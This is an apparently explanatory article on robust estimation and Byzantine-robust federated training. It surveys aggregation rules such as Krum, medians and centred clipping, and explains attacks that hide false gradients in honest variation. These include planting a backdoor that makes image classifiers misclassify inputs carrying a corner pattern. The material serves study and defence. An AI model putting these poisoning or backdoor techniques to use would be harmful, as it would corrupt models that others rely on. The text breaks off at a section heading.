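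For every set of words, Qiao and Valiant's first algorithm counts how many phones sent 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *k* words from the set. It then looks for a frequency, or a narrow range of frequencies, that would produce nearly the same counts on honest phones. This avoids the median's problem with rare words. The algorithm then finds a distribution that agrees with the estimates for all sets. With *n* words there are up to 2^*n* sets, about a billion for 30 words, so the method is impractical for most vocabularies. Its theorem also requires *ε* to be below 1/900. A second algorithm uses the frequency of every possible sequence of *k* words, which is feasible only for very short batches.

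Two groups independently found faster methods in 2019. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) uses a sequence of increasingly large convex optimisation problems to look for a large group of phones whose reports vary no more than honest reports should. The method runs in polynomial time for any fixed step in the sequence, but getting close to the best possible error takes time of the order *n*^(log 1/*ε*), which grows faster than any polynomial.

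Every step of Jain and Orlitsky's method runs in polynomial time. For a set of words, the method compares the actual variance of the set's frequency across phones with *f*(1 − *f*)/*k*, the variance that honest phones would have if their average frequency were *f*. Corrupted phones that pull the average away from the truth raise the actual variance much more than the predicted one. Honest data can have a high variance for one set and a low variance for another, so the coordinator has to look at the difference between the two variances rather than the actual variance alone.

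There are still 2^*n* sets, but a known approximation algorithm finds one whose difference is at least 56% of the largest. If this difference is small enough, no set can be badly corrupted and the coordinator stops. Otherwise it deletes phones at random, and is more likely to delete those far from the median on that set. The stopping rule ensures that each deleted phone has at least a 95% chance of being corrupted.

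Both efficient methods exceed the lower bound on error by a factor of about √log(1/*ε*), which is 1.8 for *ε* = 0.04. The constants in the proof matter more. For 4% corruption and 200 samples per phone, Jain and Orlitsky's theorem guarantees an L1 error of at most 0.69, but corruption can shift the plain average by at most 0.08. The guaranteed bound falls below 0.08 only at about 15,000 samples per phone.

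The evidence for smaller batches comes from simulations. With 1,000 samples per phone and 40% of phones corrupted, the method was nearly as accurate as an estimate from someone who knew which phones were uncorrupted. It was far more accurate than the plain average, and it still worked well with 49% corrupted. Jain and Orlitsky tried false distributions at various distances from the truth and reported the worst result. Distributions at an intermediate distance did the most harm, because the method easily removed distant ones and close ones did little damage.

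### How a suspicious phone loses weight

Chen, Li and Moitra (2020), in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches*, combined the two approaches and replaced random deletion with a gradual reduction in weight. Their *soft filter* starts with equal weights for all phones. In each round, it finds the direction in which the reports vary most beyond the prediction, a direction being roughly a set of words. It gives each phone a score, the squared distance of its report from the weighted average in that direction, and multiplies the phone's weight by

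1 − score/highest score.

In an example with 100 phones, one word has a true frequency of 0.5. The reports from the 96 honest phones have a standard deviation of 0.035, and the four corrupted phones report 0.70, so the average is 0.508. The predicted variance is 0.00125, but the actual variance is 0.0027, more than twice as much. The corrupted phones each score 0.037, the highest score, so their weight falls to zero. The honest phones score 0.0013 on average and lose 3.6% of their weight. The total weight removed is equivalent to 3.4 honest phones and all four corrupted ones.

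A round takes more weight from corrupted phones than from honest ones if the corrupted phones account for more than half of the total weighted score. Chen, Li and Moitra prove that they account for more than half whenever the excess variance is large enough. If the four phones report 0.57 instead, the actual variance is only 11% above the prediction, and most of the total score belongs to honest phones. Another round would mainly remove honest data, so the filter stops, leaving the average 0.0028 too high, an error of the same order as the floor.

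The 2020 method also uses prior knowledge of the distribution's shape. If a few polynomial pieces describe the distribution well, the number of phones needed grows with a power of the logarithm of *n* instead of *n* itself. This requires values with a natural order, which a list of words lacks. The 2019 paper gives the example of prices, where the coordinator estimates how many people would buy at each price. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) extended batch methods to continuous data and to classification.

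### Hiding one person's batch

Even the finished estimate can reveal something private, such as an unusual name that only one person types. *Differential privacy* limits how much the probabilities of the possible outputs can change when part of the data is replaced. In the *person-level* version, that part is one person's whole batch. This is much like robustness, since both limit the influence of a single phone.

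Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026) use this connection directly in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*. Their score counts how many batches the coordinator would have to discard before the rest looked like honest data with a given set of frequencies. Replacing one person's batch changes the score by at most one. A general method then turns the score into a private estimate. Earlier work had achieved either a weaker form of privacy in polynomial time or the full form in more than polynomial time.

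For a total variation error of *a* and a privacy parameter *p*, where a smaller *p* means stronger privacy, the number of phones required is of the order

*n*/(*a*²*k*) + *n*/(*a*√*k* · *p*) + *n*/*p*.

For 1,000 words, 200 samples per phone and an error of 0.01, the first term is 50,000 phones, ignoring constants and logarithms. These phones are needed even without privacy. Privacy adds about 8,000 phones for *p* = 1 and about 81,000 for *p* = 0.1.

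The same algorithm also tolerates corrupted phones, with the usual extra factor of √log(1/*ε*). Kamath and colleagues give evidence that efficient algorithms can't avoid this factor. They prove that algorithms that access the data only through approximate averages can't remove it in general without an impractical number of queries or extremely precise answers.

The guarantee covers only what the coordinator publishes. The coordinator still reads every batch, unlike in systems where each phone adds noise before sending anything.

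### A few false words on every phone

So far, the attacker has controlled every word on 4% of the phones. Suppose it instead controls 4% of the words on every phone, for instance through a tampered keyboard update. The total number of false words is the same. If the update replaces each word with the target word with probability 4%, the target word's frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.52 on every phone.

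Each batch now looks exactly like one from an honest phone whose owner uses the word 52% of the time. The variance across phones is 0.52 × 0.48/200, which matches the formula, so the filter removes nothing. The L1 error is 0.04, twenty times the floor for corrupted phones, and neither longer batches nor more phones reduce it.

Jain and Orlitsky describe a pair of cases for pooled samples that also applies to phones. A word never occurs in the first case and has a frequency of 0.04 in the second. An attacker who can replace 4% of the words on each phone can make the first case look like the second, so any algorithm's estimate has an L1 error of at least 0.04 in one of them.

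Batches help only if most of them contain no false words. An attacker with a limited number of false words does more harm by spreading them thinly across phones, as with the twenty bad points in the ten-site example. But this requires access to nearly every phone, which an attacker could get by controlling the update system but not by using a collection of hostile accounts.

### Training a model on data from many sources

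Sites often hold labelled examples instead of words, and the coordinator wants a model that predicts the labels. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that the distinction between corrupted samples and corrupted sources matters just as much here. They cite a classical result for a single dataset in which an attacker can change a fraction *α* of the examples. No algorithm can get the error rate below 2*α* (8% if *α* is 4%) with a probability above one half, even if it has unlimited data and a perfect model exists.

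If the attacker corrupts whole sources instead, and fewer than half of them, the error can approach that of the best available model as each source contributes more data. The coordinator first measures the *discrepancy* between every pair of datasets, which is the largest difference any model can have between its average losses on the two. It keeps each source that is close to at least half of the others and trains on their combined data. Corrupted sources are in the minority, so each kept source must be close to at least one honest source. Even if a kept source is corrupted, its data can do little harm to the model.

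For *N* sources with *m* examples each, the excess error is of the order

1/√((1 − *α*)*Nm*) + *α*/√*m*,

leaving out constants and logarithms. With 100 sources of 10,000 examples each, four of them corrupted, the terms are 0.0010 and 0.0004. An honest source that trained alone would have an excess error of about 0.01, so it gains from cooperating even though some of its partners are malicious. The coordinator doesn't need to know how many sources are corrupted, as long as they are a minority.

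Adding sources reduces only the first term. Konstantinov and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to *α*/*m*, so more sources can't make up for having little data from each. They also show that the coordinator must keep the sources separate. If it merges them and trains on them as one dataset, there are cases where the error rate exceeds *α*/(8(1 − *α*)) with probability above 5%, no matter how much data it has. At 4% corruption, this error threshold is about 0.5%.

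These rates apply if the set of corrupted sources is fixed before anyone sees the data. A stronger attacker sees all the datasets before choosing which to replace, so it can also remove the most useful honest sources. The proven bound then replaces *α* with its fourth root, which turns 0.04 into 0.45. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that this increase comes from their method of proof and not from the problem itself.

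The result is about the amount of data and ignores computation time. To find the discrepancy exactly, the coordinator must search all possible models for the one on which two datasets differ most, which is hard for large neural networks. The theorem also assumes all honest sources draw from the same distribution.

### When some sources are known to be worse

Until now, the coordinator has had no reason to suspect one phone more than another. In practice it may know that an old phone model often sends faulty data, or that one hospital makes more recording errors than another. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) studies the case where each sample has its own known probability of corruption. The phone problem fits this case if the coordinator treats each phone's list of frequencies as one sample.

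For values within a fixed range, a very simple rule is optimal up to a constant factor. The coordinator chooses a threshold *t*, discards every sample whose corruption probability is above *t* and averages the rest. If *N*(*t*) samples remain, the squared error is of the order

1/*N*(*t*) + *t*²,

multiplied by the square of the range. The first term is the chance error from having fewer samples, and the second is the possible damage from corruption. The coordinator picks the threshold that minimises the sum.

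Suppose 1,000 phones each have a 1% chance of being corrupted and another 9,000 each have a 10% chance. Using only the more reliable phones gives an error of 0.001 + 0.0001, or 0.0011. Using all of them gives 0.0001 + 0.01, or 0.0101, so the coordinator does better to discard nine-tenths of its data. If there were only 100 of the more reliable phones, the two choices would be about equal.

The rule needs the corruption rates only to within a constant factor, and Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest estimating them from past performance. An attacker could exploit this by having phones behave well until their estimated rates are low. The statistical model also assumes that samples are corrupted independently. If an attacker takes over all phones of a supposedly reliable phone model at once, the rule keeps the corrupted phones.

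For data with many dimensions, a gap remains between what the threshold rule achieves and what Chaudhuri and colleagues can prove impossible. They also propose weights that decrease gradually as the corruption rate rises. These weights did better than the threshold in some preliminary tests on simulated data, but do not yet have a better guarantee.

### A small set of trusted data

Trusted data can help even when most phones are corrupted. Suppose 60% of the phones report a frequency of about 0.70 for a word and 40% report about 0.50. If the coordinator has 500 samples that it knows to be honest, their average has a standard error of 0.022, which is enough to show that the smaller group is right. The coordinator can then get a precise estimate from that group's much larger dataset. But if the corrupted phones reported 0.52, the gap between the groups would be smaller than the standard error,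 so a small trusted set protects mainly against large errors.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, apply this idea to training a model. The coordinator measures the discrepancy *d*ᵢ between each source and a small reference dataset from the target distribution. It then chooses weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *λ*√(Σ *w*ᵢ²/*m*ᵢ),

where *m*ᵢ is the number of examples at source *i*. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference data. The second favours spreading the weight over many examples. If *λ* is very large, each source counts in proportion to its size, as in ordinary training. If *λ* is close to zero, all the weight goes to the source most similar to the reference data. The coordinator picks a value in between by testing on the reference data.

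The method needs no limit on the number of corrupted sources. In Konstantinov and Lampert's experiments, it consistently beat both training on all the data and training on the reference data alone. However, their theory assumes that a bad source still draws its examples at random from some distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses each example individually. If the sources compute their own discrepancies to keep their data private, a corrupted one can also report zero. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest secure hardware to ensure that each source does the calculation correctly.

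Other methods use trusted data to judge the updates that sites send during federated learning. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, FLTrust, in which the coordinator trains on a small clean dataset to produce its own update. The coordinator scores each site's update by how closely its direction matches this one, rescales the updates to a common size, and averages them using the scores as weights. Because of the rescaling, an attacker can't gain influence by sending a very large update. FLTrust needs an honest coordinator and clean data that produce an update in roughly the right direction for every site.

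Kritharakis and colleagues test the submitted models directly. Each site trains the shared model on its own data and returns the result. The coordinator calculates each returned model's loss on the trusted data, splits the losses into a low group and a high group, and averages the models in the low group. If seven models have losses of 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, the coordinator averages only the first three, although they are a minority.

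To see why one honest site can be enough, suppose the loss on the trusted data is always within *δ* of the true loss. If the coordinator keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the trusted data, its true loss is at most 2*δ* higher than that of the best honest model, however many false models there are. The method needs an honest coordinator with representative trusted data, at least one honest site in every round, and participation by all sites in every round.

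In tests with ten sites and three collections of small images, the method did better than the mean, the median and the trimmed mean. The attackers swapped labels, reversed their updates or added random noise, and they did not cooperate with one another. The tests did not include an attacker who trains a model to do well on ordinary data and fail only on rare inputs. Such a model would have a low loss on the trusted data. Even when nobody attacks, the coordinator discards honest sites, because dividing the sites into two groups by loss always produces a high-loss group unless all the losses are equal.

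## Training an image classifier when some machines send false gradients

When many machines train one model together, the coordinator usually has no trusted data, so it has to judge gradients by comparing them with each other. In most published tests, the model is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) cites a report that Google used 16,000 processors to train an image classifier in 2012.

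### One round of training

In each round of *stochastic gradient descent*, the coordinator sends the current parameters to every machine. Each machine computes the gradient on a small random sample of its images, called a *mini-batch*, and the coordinator combines the gradients to update the parameters. Because the mini-batches are random, an honest machine's gradient equals the true gradient plus noise. Making the mini-batch four times as large halves the noise.

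In the simplest version, the coordinator averages the gradients. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single corrupted machine can set this average to any vector. Suppose nine honest machines send values for one parameter that add up to 18, an average of 2. A corrupted tenth machine can send −38, which brings the total to −20 and the average to −2, so the parameter moves the wrong way. It can do the same for every other parameter. Changing the weights in the average doesn't help unless the corrupted machine's weight is zero, and the corrupted machine's identity is unknown.

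### Krum: choosing one report by its neighbours

An alternative is to pick the report with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This withstands one corrupted machine, but not two working together. The first sends a vector far from the rest, which pulls the average of all reports towards it. The second sends that average, which is picked because it always has the smallest sum.

The table shows this for seven machines and a model with two parameters. Machines A to E are honest, and the mean of their gradients is (2, 2). Machines F and G are corrupted.

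| Machine | Report | Squared distances to all others | Squared distances to the three nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3,711 | 5 |
| B | (2, 2) | 3,704 | 3 |
| C | (3, 2) | 3,571 | 5 |
| D | (2, 3) | 3,711 | 5 |
| E | (1, 2) | 3,851 | 5 |
| F | (62, 2) | 20,504 | 9,581 |
| G | (12, 2) | 3,004 | 282 |

G has the smallest total in the third column, so the coordinator would choose (12, 2), which is also the plain mean of the seven reports.

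Blanchard and colleagues' rule, *Krum*, ignores distant reports when it scores each machine. With *n* machines, of which up to *f* are corrupted, the coordinator adds up the squared distances from each report to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. It then uses only the report with the lowest score. Here *n* is 7 and *f* is 2, so each score covers three neighbours. B has the lowest score, 3, and F's report can no longer cause G's to be selected.

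Krum requires *n* to be greater than 2*f* + 2. It may still select a corrupted report, but only if that report's score is at least as low as every honest machine's, which limits how far it can be from the honest reports. Krum needs only the distances between pairs of reports. Searching for the group of *n* − *f* reports that lie closest together would also limit how far a selected report can be from the honest ones, but with 100 machines, ten of them corrupted, there are about 17 trillion groups to search.

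The chosen vector is guaranteed to point, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, but only if the noise in honest reports is small compared with the gradient. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, with 100 machines and ten corrupted ones, the true gradient must be about 21 times as long as the typical error of an honest report. Larger mini-batches help meet this condition, but the gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a good solution, so the condition eventually fails. The proof therefore shows only that training reaches a region where the error surface is almost flat.

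Krum also wastes most of the work, because it uses one machine's gradient and keeps that machine's noise. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a later bound for a slightly adapted version that tolerates any minority of corrupted machines. The squared error is at most

6(1 + *f*/(*n* − 2*f*))

times the average squared distance of the honest reports from their mean. That factor is 6.75 for ten corrupted machines out of 100, while the lower bound for any rule, from the first section, is 0.125. Blanchard and colleagues already suggested selecting several reports in turn and averaging them. This variant, now usually called MultiKrum, is still a subject of research, for instance in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

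### Medians and trimmed means of gradients

The *coordinate-wise median* and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. For the seven reports above, the median is (2, 2), and the trimmed mean, after dropping two values from each end, is (2.33, 2). The result of either method may not match any machine's report.

The *geometric median* treats each report as a whole. It is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all reports. Because the distances are not squared, each report pulls on the result with the same force however far away it is, so F would have no more influence at 62 million than it has at 62. In the example, the geometric median is about (2.58, 2). F and G both pull it to the right, but the honest reports keep it between B and C.

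Yin and colleagues worked out how accurate such rules can be. Suppose *m* machines hold *n* examples each and a fraction *α* of the machines is corrupted. With the trimmed mean, the error in the trained parameters is of the order

*α*/√*n* + 1/√(*nm*),

leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters. For *α* = 0.1, *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, both terms are 0.001. A machine that trained alone would have an error of about 0.01. With 10,000 machines instead of 100, the second term falls to 0.0001 but the first stays at 0.001, just as more phones couldn't lower the floor in the keyboard example.

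Yin and colleagues also prove that no method can beat this rate when the loss is *strongly convex* (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). An earlier method by Chen, Su and Xu averaged the machines' gradients in groups and took the geometric median of the averages. The first term of its rate is √*α*/√*n*, or about 0.003 here, and the method fails if each group contains one corrupted machine.

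The median's rate has an additional term, 1/*n*, because the median of skewed values differs from their mean. The term is only 0.0001 in this example, since averages over 10,000 examples are nearly symmetric. If each machine had 25 examples, the term would be 0.04, twice each of the other terms. However, the median requires only limited variance and skewness, while the trimmed mean requires extreme gradients to be very rare and the coordinator to know an upper limit on *α*.

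Both results assume that honest machines draw their data independently from the same distribution. This is reasonable if a company shuffles one collection of images and divides them among its own machines. A neural network's loss is not convex, so for such models the theorems guarantee only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that if the analysis assumes only a limit on how much gradients vary in each direction, the error of both rules can exceed the optimum by a factor of √*d* for *d* parameters, or 1,000 for a million parameters. Some methods avoid this factor, but many of them take too long to compute for large models.

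Yin and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The corrupted machines changed every label *y* to 9 − *y* but otherwise followed the procedure, without adapting their reports to the aggregation rule. With one of ten machines corrupted, the accuracy of a neural network trained with the plain mean fell from 94.3% to 77.3%. It reached 87.4% with the median and 90.7% with the trimmed mean. In a simpler model with two of 40 machines corrupted, accuracy was 76.8% with the mean, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean, compared with 88.0% without corruption.

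### Attacks hidden in honest variation

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can do serious harm without sending anything unusual, which the early defences had assumed was impossible. In this attack, the corrupted machines all send the same report, which differs from the honest mean by about one standard deviation in every parameter. Many honest machines are further from the mean on any single parameter, so the false values do not stand out.

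High dimension makes the attack much more effective. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest values vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Two honest reports are then about √2,000,000, or 1,414, apart. A false report that is off by 0.5 in every parameter is about 1,118 from each honest one, so it is closer to the honest reports than they are to each other. Its distance to the other false reports is zero, which improves its Krum score further.

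The false report is also 500 from the honest mean, while a typical honest report is 1,000 away. It does more damage because its error always points in the same direction. Over 100 rounds, a steady error of 500 adds up to 50,000, while random errors of length 1,000 largely cancel and typically add up to about 10,000.

Baruch and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with the training data divided among 51 machines. On CIFAR-10 they corrupted about 20% of the machines and shifted each parameter by one standard deviation. They report that accuracy fell by 28% with the plain mean, 45% with a trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. These figures must be relative, because the model reached only 59.6% accuracy without an attack and could not have lost 66 percentage points. Krum's accuracy would then be about 20%,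 compared with 10% for guessing.

Bulyan is a 2018 rule that El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault designed to fix another weakness of Krum, which is that it can select a report with one extreme value. With a million parameters, an attacker can change one parameter by 100 standard deviations and increase the squared distance to an honest report by only about 0.5%. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of candidates, then takes a trimmed mean of each parameter. The trimmed mean removes the extreme value, but it doesn't protect against small changes to all million parameters. The selection step can also increase the share of false reports. If 12 of 51 machines are corrupted, Bulyan selects 27 candidates, which may include all 12 false reports.

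The plain mean did best because it averages the corrupted reports with the honest ones. If 20% of the machines shift their reports by one standard deviation, the mean moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. Krum selects a single report, so when it selects a corrupted one, its result moves by the full standard deviation. Even with 5% of machines corrupted, Krum lost 33% of its accuracy. Still, the coordinator can't safely go back to the mean.

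The attackers don't need to see the honest reports. The defender's guarantee assumes that all machines draw data from the same distribution, and if they do, the corrupted machines can estimate the honest mean and spread from their own data.

Small shifts can also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. With 24% of machines corrupted, Baruch and colleagues made CIFAR-10 models give a chosen wrong answer for images with a particular pattern in one corner. The attack worked on 81% of such images with the trimmed mean and 95% with Krum. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 59.6% to 55.6% with the trimmed mean and to 52.5% with Krum, which a coordinator might not find suspicious in a new task.

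All of this is consistent with Yin and colleagues' theorem, which allows an error proportional to the spread among the honest machines' gradients. Small mini-batches make that spread large, and the attack introduces an error within the allowed limit in every round.

The *inner-product attack* in *Fall of Empires* (2019) also hides in the spread, but it aims more specifically to give the combined gradient a negative inner product with the true one, meaning that the angle between them is greater than 90 degrees. The next small step then increases the error instead of reducing it. To achieve this, the corrupted machines send a small vector that points opposite to the honest mean.

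Suppose the true gradient in the seven-machine example has shrunk to (0.2, 0.2) late in training, while the honest reports are as spread out as before. If F and G both send (−0.1, −0.1), their Krum scores are 0.76, while B's is 1.36, so the coordinator uses a false gradient with the wrong sign. Early in training, when the gradient was (2, 2), a vector pointing the opposite way would have been too far from the honest reports for Krum to select it.

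The median can fail too. *Fall of Empires* gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two false ones, −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1. This median is within the honest range, as guaranteed, but has the wrong sign. Both attacks work best when the noise in honest gradients is large compared with the gradient itself.

### Why a rule needs a memory

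Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, explain why a better rule for a single round can't solve this. They first show that several rules can fail even without an attacker. Suppose an odd number of honest machines each report +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is zero, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many machines there are.

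A similar problem occurred in a test on MNIST with unequal classes, where half of the images belonged to the first class, a quarter to the second, and so on. All 16 machines drew from this mixture and computed each gradient on one image, so most reports in a round came from the two largest classes. The median, the geometric median and Krum treated the rest as outliers. The resulting models learned only those two classes and reached 75% accuracy, which is the two classes' share of the test images. Larger mini-batches reduce the problem because each one mixes several classes.

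Their second result concerns rules that treat each round separately. Such a rule gives the same answer if the machines swap names between rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any rule of this kind there are training problems on which the expected error stays at least of the order

*δσ*²/*μ*,

where *δ* is the corrupted fraction, *σ*² is the variance of an honest gradient and *μ* measures how steeply the bowl-shaped loss curves. The number of rounds doesn't appear in the formula, so longer training doesn't help. The result needs enough corrupted machines, but the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. It covers Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median.

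As with the floor for phones, a few slightly shifted reports can look like honest variation in a single round. If the coordinator keeps no record of which machine sent each report, the next round looks the same. It has to track individual machines across rounds to detect that the same ones always send reports shifted to the same side.

*Momentum* supplies this memory without requiring the coordinator to keep any records. Each machine sends a running average of its gradients in place of the latest one:

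new average = (1 − *β*) × new gradient + *β* × old average.

With *β* = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten rounds, and with *β* = 0.99 roughly the last hundred. Suppose honest values for a parameter have a standard deviation of 1, and a corrupted machine always sends a value 0.5 above their mean. In a single round, that value is half a standard deviation from the mean, too close to stand out. After many rounds with *β* = 0.9, the honest machines' averages have a standard deviation of 0.23, so the corrupted machine's average is 2.2 standard deviations from the mean. With *β* = 0.99, it is seven standard deviations from the mean.

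A corrupted machine can ignore the formula and send anything, but to stay within half a standard deviation of the honest averages, it must reduce its shift from 0.5 to about 0.11 or 0.035. Momentum therefore limits the harm even if the coordinator never identifies the machine. But the average includes gradients computed at earlier parameters, so a longer memory requires smaller steps to keep the gradient from changing much while the average builds up.

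All of this assumes that the same machines are corrupted throughout. If a different group can be corrupted in each round, the lower bound applies to every method, including those with a memory. It also assumes that machines cannot discard a bad history by rejoining under a new name. Karimireddy and colleagues propose registering all participants in advance to prevent this.

### Centred clipping

Momentum makes honest reports more alike, but the coordinator still needs a rule for combining them. Karimireddy and colleagues propose *centred clipping*. The coordinator starts from a reference vector *v*, normally the previous round's result, and measures how far each report is from it. If the distance is greater than a radius *τ*, it shortens the difference to *τ* and keeps the direction. It then adds the average of these differences to *v*:

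new *v* = *v* + (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *v*) × min(1, *τ*/‖*x*ᵢ − *v*‖),

where *x*ᵢ is the report of machine *i* and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

With *v* = (1, 2) and *τ* = 2, the honest reports in the table are all within *τ* of *v*, so they count in full. F differs from *v* by 61 and G by 11, and the coordinator shortens both differences to 2. The new result is (2.29, 2), close to the honest mean of (2, 2). No machine can move the result by more than *τ*/*n*, which is 0.29 for these seven reports.

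Unlike the median, this rule gives unusual honest reports some influence. On the unequal MNIST data, the classifier trained with it also learned the small classes. The rule needs only one distance per machine, whereas Krum needs one for every pair. A smaller radius limits corrupted machines more but slows training. In theory, the radius should be proportional to the spread of the reports, so momentum, which reduces that spread, allows a smaller radius.

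The guarantee for centred clipping covers a corrupted fraction *δ* of up to 10%. Let *ρ*² be the expected squared distance between two honest reports. After enough clipping steps, the expected squared distance between the result and the honest mean is at most about 4,000*δρ*². One step is enough if the starting point is good. No rule can guarantee less than *δρ*², so only the constant in the bound can be improved. At 10% corruption the bound is 400*ρ*², which is larger than the expected squared error from choosing one honest report at random. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to reduce the constant.

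The guarantee for the whole training process is more informative. With momentum and a suitable rule, the average squared length of the true gradient over *T* rounds is of the order

√((*σ*²/*T*)(1/*n* + *δ*)).

This falls to zero as *T* grows, which the lower bound shows is impossible for methods without a memory. For 100 machines with 10% corrupted, 1/*n* + *δ* is 0.11, compared with 0.01 if all are honest. Reaching the same accuracy therefore takes about 11 times as many rounds, again ignoring constants. Adding machines barely helps, because *δ* stays at 0.1.

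Karimireddy and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 25 machines and mini-batches of 32 images. They compared centred clipping with Krum, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median under four attacks: Baruch and colleagues' attack, the inner-product attack, false labels and corrupted bits. Momentum generally improved every rule, especially against the first two attacks. Centred clipping did best in almost all cases, and against those two attacks it performed nearly as well as training without attackers.

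The paper is inconsistent about how many machines were corrupted. The main text gives five of the 25, or 11 for the inner-product attack, while the appendix gives 11 throughout. Even five is 20%, twice the share the theorem covers, so the proof can't explain the good results. Each experiment was run at least twice, which is few for comparing rules with similar accuracy.

Attacks can also get through if the coordinator uses its memory only to exclude machines. Safeguard, a 2021 method by Allen-Zhu and others, tracks each machine's behaviour and removes suspects from the next round onwards, so a machine that has behaved well can still get one enormous report accepted. In a test with ten machines, four of them corrupted, Karimireddy and colleagues showed that a single round of such reports ruined the model beyond recovery when Safeguard was used. Centred clipping limited the same reports immediately.

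### Comparing rules under the same attacks

These papers used different models, attacks and settings, so their results can't be combined to rank the rules. González and colleagues built ByzFL, an open-source library, to make comparisons fairer. It includes MultiKrum, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, centred clipping and several newer rules, along with attacks such as reversed gradients, false labels and the two hidden attacks. A hidden attack of fixed strength may work well against one rule and hardly affect another, so ByzFL can also search for the strength that pushes a given rule's result furthest from the honest mean.

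ByzFL records the highest test accuracy that the model reaches during training under each attack, and scores the aggregation rule by the lowest of these values. A rule that reaches 85%, 80% and 45% under three attacks scores 45%, while one that reaches 70%, 68% and 66% scores 66%. The second rule ranks higher, although the first has the higher average. The score is somewhat generous because it assumes that the coordinator can tell which round produced the best model. It also depends on which attacks are tested, since adding an attack can lower the score but never raise it.

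González and colleagues' 2025 paper presents the library and does not rank the rules. Its one worked example uses the trimmed mean, with two extra steps that make the reports more alike before the rule combines them. Ten honest machines hold very different data, and two others are corrupted. The trimmed mean did well against the strengthened version of Baruch and colleagues' attack but did worse against two other attacks. A rule therefore can't be called robust just because it withstands the attack that discredited the early rules.

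*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that adjusts each machine's weight during training. The coordinator looks for weights that reduce the combined loss after the next update. It limits how large any weight can be and sets a fixed number of weights to zero. If *f* machines may be corrupted, the coordinator drops *f* machines under the strictest limits and weights the rest equally. Looser limits let it give more weight to honest machines with rare classes.

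The method needs a second exchange in each round, in which the machines report their losses and gradients on a trial update. The theory allows for corrupted machines lying in this exchange too. Parsa and colleagues report that their method consistently beat existing ones on two datasets under five attacks, and that its advantage was clearest when many machines were corrupted and the honest machines held very different data. They ran these comparisons themselves, which is also a limitation of the earlier claims for Krum, Bulyan and centred clipping.

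## Honest sites whose data differ

Momentum and larger mini-batches make honest reports more alike by averaging out random noise, but they can't remove real differences between the sites' data. A hospital that treats only children will send different gradients from one that treats only adults, however many records each averages.

To study this problem, researchers often sort the MNIST digits by label and cut the sorted list into equal parts, one for each honest site. With 20 honest sites, each part has 3,000 images, so no site has more than two of the ten digits. Together the sites hold every digit in roughly equal numbers, and a model trained on the plain mean of their gradients learns to recognize all ten.

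### How a median loses four digits

Suppose ten honest sites each hold a different digit, and one parameter matters only for digits with a closed loop, which are 0, 6, 8 and 9. The four sites with these digits each report −1 for that parameter, and the other six report 0. If the coordinator uses the mean, it gets −0.4 and increases the parameter. If it uses the median, it gets 0, so the parameter never changes and the model never learns to use loops.

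Krum also ignores the four sites. With an allowance of three corrupted sites, each report's score covers its five nearest neighbours. A site that reports 0 has five others that also report 0, so it scores 0. A site that reports −1 has only three others that also report −1, so its other two neighbours bring its score to 2 and Krum never picks it. In a real model, Krum copies one site's entire report, so each round trains the model on that site's digits alone.

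Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the effect without any corrupted sites. They also made the digits unequal, keeping about half as many images of each digit as of the one before, so the most common digit had 500 times as many images as the rarest. When all sites drew from the same mixture, every rule reached at least 97.7% accuracy. When the images were instead sorted by label, Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. The plain mean and centred clipping both stayed at about 98.8%. (The main text gives 20 sites and the appendix 24.)

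By their account, the weaker models had learned only the two or three most common digits. The test images were skewed the same way, with the three most common digits making up about 87% of them. On a test with equal numbers of each digit, a model that had learned only three would score about 30%. Larger mini-batches don't help, because a bigger sample from a site that has only sevens still contains only sevens.

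### The mimic attack

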